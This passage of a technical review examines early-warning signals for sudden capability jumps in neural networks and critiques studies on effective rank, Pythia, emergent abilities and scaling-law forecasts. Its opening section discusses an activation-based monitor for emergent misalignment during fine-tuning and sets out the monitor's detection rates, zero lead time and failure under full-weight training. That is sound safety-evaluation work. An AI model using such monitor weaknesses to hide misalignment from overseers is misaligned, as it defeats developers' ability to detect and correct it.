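Defining the event in advance avoids part of the dispute. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. Their monitor measures how far fine-tuning has moved the average activation along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and uses these measurements to estimate the share of misaligned answers. They calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

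One combination of the seven directions accounted for 78.6% of the differences between the calibration runs, which again suggests an order parameter. But two checkpoints of the same model had misaligned shares of 4.0% and 29.2% despite almost equal values of this combination. The combination alone therefore does not determine even the current behaviour, though the seven directions together did much better. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

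These rates measure how well the monitor detects misalignment, not how early it warns. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. Nghiem and colleagues' training method favours simultaneous alarms because it counts an alarm at a still-safe checkpoint as an error. A monitor that labelled every checkpoint correctly would therefore have a lead time of zero. The 2.0% false-alarm rate is per checkpoint, and each run had 13 checkpoints, so the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm could be higher.

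The monitor is still useful for deciding when to run expensive behavioural tests, but it may need recalibrating when the training method changes. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the total movement levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

If the change is gradual, whether a warning counts as early or late can depend on the chosen threshold. Suppose the share of misaligned answers rises steadily from zero to 20% over 200 steps. An alarm at step 80 comes 20 steps after the share reaches 6% and 20 steps before it reaches 10%. Reporting the predicted share at each future step would be more informative than reporting a lead time, and a developer could then decide how much misalignment to tolerate.

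The same uncertainty weakens the fourth test of the covariance method. Fine-tuning on any new data can shift many losses together, so a rise in heat capacity before misalignment might reflect only the change of data. A stronger test would fine-tune some copies of a model on risky answers and others on safe answers of equal length, using the same questions and learning rate. If heat capacity rose equally in both groups, the rise would reflect fine-tuning itself. A rise only in the risky runs, before the share of misaligned answers increased, would be a warning of misalignment even if that share then grew without a jump.

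## Many abilities in one model: a test on 119 jumps

Most of the experiments so far followed one ability in each network. A language model acquires many abilities in a single run, so a developer would want a warning that also indicates which one is coming. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks at once and compared five possible signals. One signal, the effective rank of the network's representations, changed before every slowly learned ability appeared. But the change came at about the same early point for all the tasks, so it gave almost no information about when each ability would appear.

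### Eight tasks in five networks

The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s), addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic (here, the remainder after a division). Each had three levels of difficulty, such as one-digit to three-digit numbers for addition. Billa trained the five networks, which had between 405,000 and 85 million weights, on an even mixture of the 24 combinations of task and level. He saved 206 checkpoints of each smaller network and 256 of each of the two largest, and tested each checkpoint on 1,000 examples per combination.

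An ability counted as acquired once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. Of the 120 combinations of task, level and size, 119 met this rule, at steps between 100 and 56,000. The exception was two-digit multiplication in the smallest network. Billa counts only about 40 independent observations, one for each combination of task and size, because the levels of a task are closely related.

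A network can reach 50% on two of the tasks by guessing. On parity, always answering "even" is right about half the time. On comparison of random three-digit numbers, always answering "less" scores almost exactly 50% and can pass the threshold by luck. The same answer scores only 45% on one-digit numbers, because the two numbers are equal a tenth of the time. All five networks "acquired" three-digit comparison before one-digit comparison, in one case at step 100. Some of the earliest of the 119 events are therefore probably not real abilities.

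### Effective rank

To compute the effective rank for a task, Billa runs 200 examples through the network and stacks the final layer's activations into a matrix. Let σₖ be the singular values of this matrix and pₖ = σₖ/Σσ the share of each in their sum. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

It equals the number of directions if all are equally strong, and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. Other researchers square the singular values first, so the shares become shares of variance and the strongest directions get more weight.

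| Singular values | Shares | Effective rank | Effective rank with squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The spectral entropy that Truong and colleagues tracked during grokking is the logarithm of the squared version divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

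Billa compared effective rank with four other measures. The first result below comes from the network with 1.8 million weights, and the others come from the smallest network.

| Measure | What it describes | Cases in which it changed before the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations | How evenly activations spread over directions | 75% |
| Fisher effective rank | How varied the gradients of single examples are | about 62% |
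| Rank of the gradient covariance | How varied the gradients of batches are | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpness | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the set of almost equally good weights shrinks | 0 of 24 |

### Why effective rank came first

In every network, the effective rank for every task collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered at least partly. Billa counts this as a precursor if both the collapse and the recovery came before the ability. At the highest difficulty level, they came first in all 14 cases for the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), but in only 6 of 25 cases for the five easy tasks.

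The perfect score on hard tasks is less impressive than it looks, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how late they emerged. The earliest of the 14 hard-task jumps came at step 5,700, so an alarm that always fired at step 1,000 would also have preceded all of them. Raising the accuracy threshold from 50% to 70% also lifts the overall precursor rate in the 7.4-million-weight network from 38% to 62%, even though this changes only the dates assigned to the jumps and leaves the representations the same.

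The test provides almost no data for estimating a false alarm rate, because only one combination, two-digit multiplication in the smallest network, never emerged. It went through the collapse like the others, so an alarm based on the collapse would have been false there, but Billa leaves this case out of the precursor rate.

The low scores of the other measures are also hard to interpret. Billa compared the local learning coefficient with accuracy by shifting one curve against the other by up to 20 checkpoints and looking for the best match. The coefficient changed together with accuracy in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the remaining case. But during the first 10,000 steps, 20 checkpoints cover only 2,000 steps, so this method could not have detected the much longer leads attributed to effective rank under the collapse-and-recovery rule.

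The Hessian measure averaged over all the tasks, which would hide a change specific to one of them. In a later version of the paper, Billa computed the sharpness and the gradient covariance separately for each task. In the smallest network, both changed before the jump on every hard task, but they were too noisy to be reliable monitors.

The log-probability that a network gives to the correct answer was a simpler warning. In every combination, it passed its midpoint before accuracy reached 50%, on average 3 times earlier for comparison and 15 times earlier for multiplication. Accuracy lags because the whole answer has to be right. If a network gets each digit of a four-digit product right 80% of the time, only 41% of its answers are correct. A signal that leads accuracy has a shorter lead over log-probability, because log-probability passes its midpoint earlier, although Billa argues that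 the lead must be longer. In the smallest network's two-digit multiplication, log-probability passed its midpoint at step 1,500, soon after the collapse.

The same difference in scoring affects the evidence that the networks encode answers before they can produce them. Billa trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the next character of the answer from the activations. Before each ability emerged, the probe was more accurate than the network, but the probe was scored on single characters and the network on whole answers. On parity, the probes scored 87% to 92% even in untrained networks. The possible answers are ODD and EVEN, so a probe that guessed the first letter at random and got every other letter right would average six of the seven letters, or 86%. The rise in probe accuracy during training is better evidence. It reached about 20 percentage points for multiplication in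 the two smallest networks, but was close to zero for modular arithmetic in two of the larger ones.

### Predicting which ability comes next

In the largest network, effective rank had collapsed for all tasks by about step 1,000. At the highest level, modular arithmetic emerged at step 6,100, addition at 11,000 and multiplication at 39,000, roughly 5,000, 10,000 and 38,000 steps after the collapse. The collapse or the recovery could be used to forecast when an ability will emerge only if some property of it varied with the length of this delay.

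For each pair of tasks in a network, Billa tested whether the lowest values of the effective rank put the two tasks in the order in which they emerged.

| Pairs of tasks | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 65 of 70 | 93% | 86% to 99% |
| Both hard | 9 of 13 | 69% | 46% to 92% |
| Both easy | 23 of 44 | 52% | 39% to 66% |
| Order reversed between network sizes | 9 of 35 | 26% | 11% to 40% |

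The 93% mostly reflects what is already clear from the task descriptions, that three-digit addition is harder than copying. Among the hard tasks, assuming that multiplication comes last would correctly order all eight pairs that include it. Guessing the other five at random would bring the expected total to 10.5 of 13, slightly better than effective rank.

The last row is the most demanding test, because a task's difficulty cannot explain why it comes first in one network and second in another. Effective rank did worse than chance here, probably because its lowest value depends mainly on the task. For modular arithmetic, that value was about 2.1 at every network size, although the highest level emerged at step 16,000 in the smallest network and at step 5,700 in one with 25 million weights. A ranking that is the same at every size cannot predict when two tasks will swap order. By the test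 of closure, effective rank therefore omits whatever determines how long an ability takes to emerge.

Some reversals may be due to chance. The later version of the paper appears to report new runs with the same settings, and the order changed there too. At the middle level in the 7.4-million-weight network, multiplication came first of the three hard tasks and addition last in the earlier version, but addition came first in the later one. One run per size is not enough to separate an effect of size from ordinary variation between runs.

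Billa suggests that the low point for modular arithmetic reflects a circle, a two-dimensional structure that is sufficient for the task. But the low point comes thousands of steps before the network can do the harder levels, so it is not evidence that the network has found such a solution. In addition, the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles for modular addition rather than one.

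One experiment tests whether intervening in training changes when an ability appears. The collapse is usually strongest in the layers nearest the output, so Billa froze single layers during the first 1,000 steps. In the smallest network, with two layers, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, while freezing the input layer made it appear earlier, at step 11,500. In a six-layer network, freezing either the first or the last layer made addition appear earlier. The results from the two-layer network could therefore come from disabling half of it, or from chance.

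### The test on Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models trained on ordinary text, with public checkpoints from throughout training. Billa examined three of them, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, on seven sets of examples covering arithmetic, grammar, facts, word analogies, logical deduction, in-context learning and general text.

Effective rank also collapsed early in the two smaller models, falling by 50% to 90% within the first few hundred steps. The seven sets had the same order by effective rank in both models. That order held throughout training, even before the models had acquired the abilities, so it probably reflects the texts more than what the models had learned.

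The task-specific warning did not recur. In the 160-million-weight model, effective rank changed after behaviour did, and in the 410-million-weight model the results were mixed. The 2.8-billion-weight model became much better at arithmetic around step 65,000, but its effective rank for arithmetic only continued a general decline.

Billa attributes the failure to a mismatch between the test examples and the training data. The small transformers were trained on exactly the tasks used to measure the signal, whereas Pythia learned many overlapping abilities from mixed text. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. One could test it with the small transformers by measuring effective rank on differently worded problems or by embedding the tasks in ordinary text.

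The small test sets may also explain the missing warning. In-context learning had 16 examples, so each answer changed the accuracy by more than six percentage points, and the effective rank could not exceed 16. Logical deduction had 26 examples. With so few, both the signal and the time at which the ability appeared are uncertain. But the arithmetic set had 200 examples, as many as Billa used to measure effective rank in the small transformers, and there was no warning there either. A third possible explanation is that the small transformers never had a task-specific warning that could transfer, only an early collapse that preceded all late abilities.

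The later version of the paper instead proposes that a warning appears only when a task is hard for the model. It reports one positive case, logical deduction in the 2.8-billion-weight model, where effective rank changed about 49,000 steps before accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy reached that level at step 143,000, the end of training, so nobody can check whether the score would have lasted. With 26 questions, 50% means 13 correct answers, and the statistical uncertainty is nearly 20 percentage points either way. The case is worth following up with more questions, but it is weak support for a general rule.

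### Phases of pretraining

The collapse is part of a longer sequence that Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found in Pythia and in OLMo-2, another family of open models. They measured effective rank with squared singular values, and also how steeply the variances fall from the strongest direction to the weakest. The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

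1. While the learning rate ramps up, the representations collapse onto a few directions and the model produces repetitive text.
2. The representations expand, and effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data.
3. The variance concentrates again in the leading directions. The match with short phrases levels off or declines slightly, while accuracy on factual questions rises.

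Li and colleagues also tested which activation directions a trained model needs. Removing the ten strongest from OLMo-2 7B lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten cut it to 15.5%, and keeping only the strongest 50 cut it to 30.8%. So the ability depends on many weaker directions. The strongest directions, like the sharp directions of the loss, are not the ones that matter most, and a few of them would make poor order parameters for this ability.

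The phases describe how pretraining unfolds and correlate with changes in behaviour, but as Billa points out, Li and colleagues did not test whether the geometry changes before behaviour does. A forecaster would also have trouble telling which phase a run is in, because OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. Compression does not always accompany broader ability either. When Li and colleagues studied a later stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, compression came with higher rewards but less varied output.

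Other work on representations has similar limits. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (2025) combines geometric and linguistic measures to describe a model's shift from memorising to abstraction. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a small transformer that learned where to break lines of text. A one-dimensional structure for counting characters formed as the model became accurate, which helps explain the jump but gives no advance warning.

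*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for a transition in a model's output text. The model, a transformer with 3.6 million weights, learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. In five runs, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with the main change around epochs 230 to 250. The study also counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio started near 1 and fell for correct words, while it started low and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. The study interprets these opposite trends as a collective reorganisation.

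The exchange would happen even if every word were right or wrong independently of the others. If a share p of the words is correct, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Both changes follow from the growing share of correct words, so the two ratios are not independent evidence of a transition.

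This calculation does not explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returned toward 1 around epochs 230 to 250, or why the variety of misspellings peaked near epoch 250. Both happened during the change, not before it, and the study leaves their use as early warnings to future work.

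## Large language models: jumps with scale

The debate about sudden abilities in large language models began when researchers gave finished models of different sizes the same task. The small models did no better than guessing, while the large ones did much better. A jump between model sizes does not show that anything happened suddenly during training. But a developer planning a larger model has much the same problem as someone watching a single training run, because in both cases the score stays flat until shortly before the jump.

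### All-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion weights. Scores for LaMDA, another family of models, jumped only at 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general design, later beat chance with 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's failure had not shown a limit of that design.

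In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and, like the multi-digit products in Billa's tests, counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

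| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in every row, but on a test of 100 questions the first two rows would look almost the same. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored language models on three-digit addition by counting the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with scale, and the curve predicted the jump in the original score.

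The table assumes that errors are independent. If errors always occurred together, so that each answer was entirely right or entirely wrong, 80% per-token accuracy would mean that 80% of answers were correct, and the scoring would create no jump. Real tasks fall between these two extremes, so researchers have to check how much of a jump comes from the scoring for each task.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, where errors cannot accumulate over a long answer. CSET adds that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smoother measures only after others had found the jumps, and that the all-or-nothing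 score is often the one that matters in practice, since a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Some jumps still appear when performance is measured differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This score stayed at chance level and then turned upwards, just as accuracy did.

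Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, for which lower is better. This score improved before the jump, but a model can improve it without knowing any answers. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75, so a model can halve its score just by learning not to be confident. Before the jump, their models did no better than 0.75.

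According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that improvement stayed abrupt on 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with pronounced breakthroughs.

The choice of measure also does not settle whether the model's internal mechanism changed. The most direct evidence comes from Pythia, the model family in which Billa's warning signal did not recur. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the last checkpoint that could not yet continue a repeated string and the first that could. Most checkpoints lie 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, and the probability of the correct token rose sharply within a single interval. The researchers copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and this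 change recovered most of the missing performance.

So the rest of the network was nearly ready, and the main change in that interval was which positions the heads attended to. The same held for completing patterns and for working out which person in a sentence receives something. Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. The experiment also can't warn of a jump in advance, because it needs the later checkpoint.

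Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task to test control during training. A one-layer transformer read 16 bits and had to output 16 more, each determined by three of the input bits, as in sparse parity. The total loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. When they added a constant bias towards the correct positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Gopalani and Hu also found that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

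These results explain particular jumps after the fact. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that no theory yet predicts which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change in its internal structure.

### Chance differences between runs

Baherwani and colleagues studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random seeds. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to continue the repeated string, but all ten runs learned to do so at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at widely different times.

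Most comparisons across scale use one run per size, which can make a smooth trend look like a jump. Suppose a run either learns a task and scores 90%, or fails and scores zero, and the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from zero to 90%, and another group repeating the study could easily find the jump at a different size. In another 41% of cases, at least one larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

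Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 training runs at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy cluster. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped abruptly, while the share of successful runs grew gradually. The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

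The runs also showed a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the apparent jump. No single-layer network could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs at that depth still failed. A study with one run per size would probably have missed the successful runs there and overestimated the minimum size.

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took the finished model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce an answer in the required form. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 runs reached about 25%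 or better. Random guessing scores 25%, so much of this jump is the model learning to answer with a letter. The experiment also tests relearning, and scores may vary more or less between runs in full pretraining.

### Pretraining loss as a threshold

Pretraining loss may be a better guide than model size to when an ability appears. This loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in each language), every model, whatever its size, stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

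The geometric average of p is 11% at a loss of 2.2 and 13.5% at a loss of 2.0, so a small change in average prediction separates a model that scores at chance from one that has begun to score above it. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same at the same loss.

This makes the loss a good predictor, but not an order parameter in this report's sense. The loss passes smoothly through 2.2, where the test score starts to behave differently. In the laser analogy, the loss would correspond more closely to the pump strength than to the field. Even that comparison is loose, because a developer can set the model's size, its data and the length of training, but not the loss itself. The loss isn't closed either, since two models of different sizes with equal losses now will generally have different losses after another 100 billion tokens.

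The loss threshold also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses on different training corpora are not directly comparable. Researchers can instead measure every model's loss on the same validation text, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the choice of text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the validation text was C4, but at a lower loss when it was computer programs.

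Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend. Not all of these failures are evidence against loss as a predictor of scores. On one yes-or-no test, one set of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a set with a wider range did show one. But another test gave a clean curve in one study and a curve that changed direction in another, though both studies used the same training corpora and differed in details such as the number of answer options.

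The runs of Zhao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Across the 80 seeds, the overall training loss formed one smooth cluster, but the loss on MMLU questions did not. Overall loss did not visibly differ between runs that had relearned the exam format and runs that had not. Because overall loss is an average over all text, it can hardly reveal a change that affects a tiny part of that text.

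### A few components of benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for governing variables in test scores. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third emphasises mainly programming.

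If S is the vector of a model's three components and C its training compute, they assume that

S ≈ θ log C + ν

logit(accuracy on a new task) ≈ β·S + α

where the logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)). The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some families get more out of the same compute, while β and α belong to the task and hold for all families. This lets a forecaster combine dozens of models from different developers in a single curve instead of relying on the three to five sizes that one developer usually releases. With so few points, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump.

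Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. For tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues registered forecasts for future models, and the forecasts held up for models released by September, including one with 405 billion weights. These forecasts are better evidence than a fit to known results. However, many of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so the method partly extrapolates a rise that had already begun.

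The large first component is weak evidence of what governs the models. If eight scores have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.77, their first component accounts for 80% of the variance. Any common cause can produce such correlations. Height, vocabulary and running speed would also share a large component among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because all three increase with age. Here the common cause could be that developers of larger models also use more and better data.

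The components also fail to meet the other requirements for an order parameter. Within a model family, they rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and this trend does not change where performance on a particular task jumps. They come from comparing finished models, so they do not describe how a network changes during training. Ruan and colleagues also did not alter a component to see what else would change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method equates a model's capabilities with its first three components. That is good enough for forecasting, but it doesn't show that three capabilities exist inside the model.

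### Forecasts from weaker models and earlier checkpoints

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give partial credit to models that can't yet solve a problem, since such a model may still predict many of the right steps. They give the model a solution written by an expert and record how well it predicts each token. They then compute 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones, with different weights for rare or uncertain tokens. The measures take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers.

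A forecast of OLMo-3-7B's final scores on ten multiple-choice tests used checkpoints up to step 80,000 of 1.4 million, about an eighteenth of the run. The measure for each test was the one that extrapolated best within those checkpoints.

| Forecast based on | Average error, in percentage points | Largest error | Tests on which it was the most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5 |
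| Training compute | 5.5 | 12.9 | 2 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 13.1 | 3 |

The new method had less than half the average error, mostly because it avoided large misses. It was the most accurate on only half the tests, and all ten forecasts concern a single training run. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where accuracy is most likely to stay flat for a long time, so the result does not show that the method can anticipate a jump. Its advantage was clearer in a comparison of 18 finished models on six hard reasoning tests. Loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores, while a combination of the new measures reached 0.81 on tests not used to fit it.

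*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that such two-stage forecasts, which predict a score from an intermediate measure, usually assume that one formula links the two over the whole range. A threshold like the one at a loss of 2.2 breaks that assumption, because results from models with higher losses give no information about the slope below the threshold.

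Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with this by moving the threshold. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task lets it beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than it would need with only a few examples in its prompt, and more examples move the threshold further. They measured the threshold loss E for different numbers of examples D, fitted

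E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

and extrapolated to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The fits used only checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, which were at or near chance without fine-tuning, and models with 7 and 13 billion weights provided the true thresholds.

On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. To test how early they could make the forecast, Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints and compared the compute of the best remaining checkpoint with that of the first model to beat chance.

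| Task | How far ahead a forecast succeeded, as a ratio of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| Primary-school mathematics problems | 3.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 |

Earlier forecasts failed, some by a wide margin, and on the mathematics problems one forecast failed between two successful ones. An error of 0.1 in the loss is also large, equivalent to more than doubling the model's size by the conversion Snell and colleagues used in a further forecast. That forecast was for a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models all scored near zero. They predicted a threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-weight model, which they translated into a model of about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because it assumes a larger model trained on the same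 data.

The four tasks were chosen because larger models were known to master them. The method has therefore been tested only on timing jumps that did occur, and its false alarm rate is unknown. Some tasks may show a threshold under fine-tuning but never a corresponding one with ordinary prompts. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability the model already has.

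### Repeated tests and signals from training

OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from much smaller models that already showed those abilities to some degree. According to Snell and colleagues, the forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute. Like the forecasts from expert solutions, benchmark components and fine-tuning, it extrapolated test performance. A developer can do the same during a training run by testing each checkpoint.

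Repeated tests measure the ability itself, but a score of zero is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If a model solves 1% of problems, a test of 100 problems has a 37% chance of showing no successes. At a success rate of 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 problems to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. Giving partial credit helps, and so does fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, because fine-tuning makes the jump appear earlier. CSET also warns that better prompting can raise a finished model's abilities considerably, so tests with today's prompts may understate them.

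Signals from training dynamics could in principle capture what these tests miss. A forecast from scale would predict that induction appears at the same point in training in all 30 of Howe's small transformers. But it appeared at different times, and the order almost exactly matched the order of alarms based on the previous-token head, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This variation between seeds makes jumps in single runs hard to predict from size.

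That alarm requires a known precursor, and even a general signal would give mostly false alarms when jumps are rare. A developer could still use a general signal to decide when to run more tests, but would have to choose which tests to run, and as CSET points out, nobody can predict an ability that they did not think to measure.
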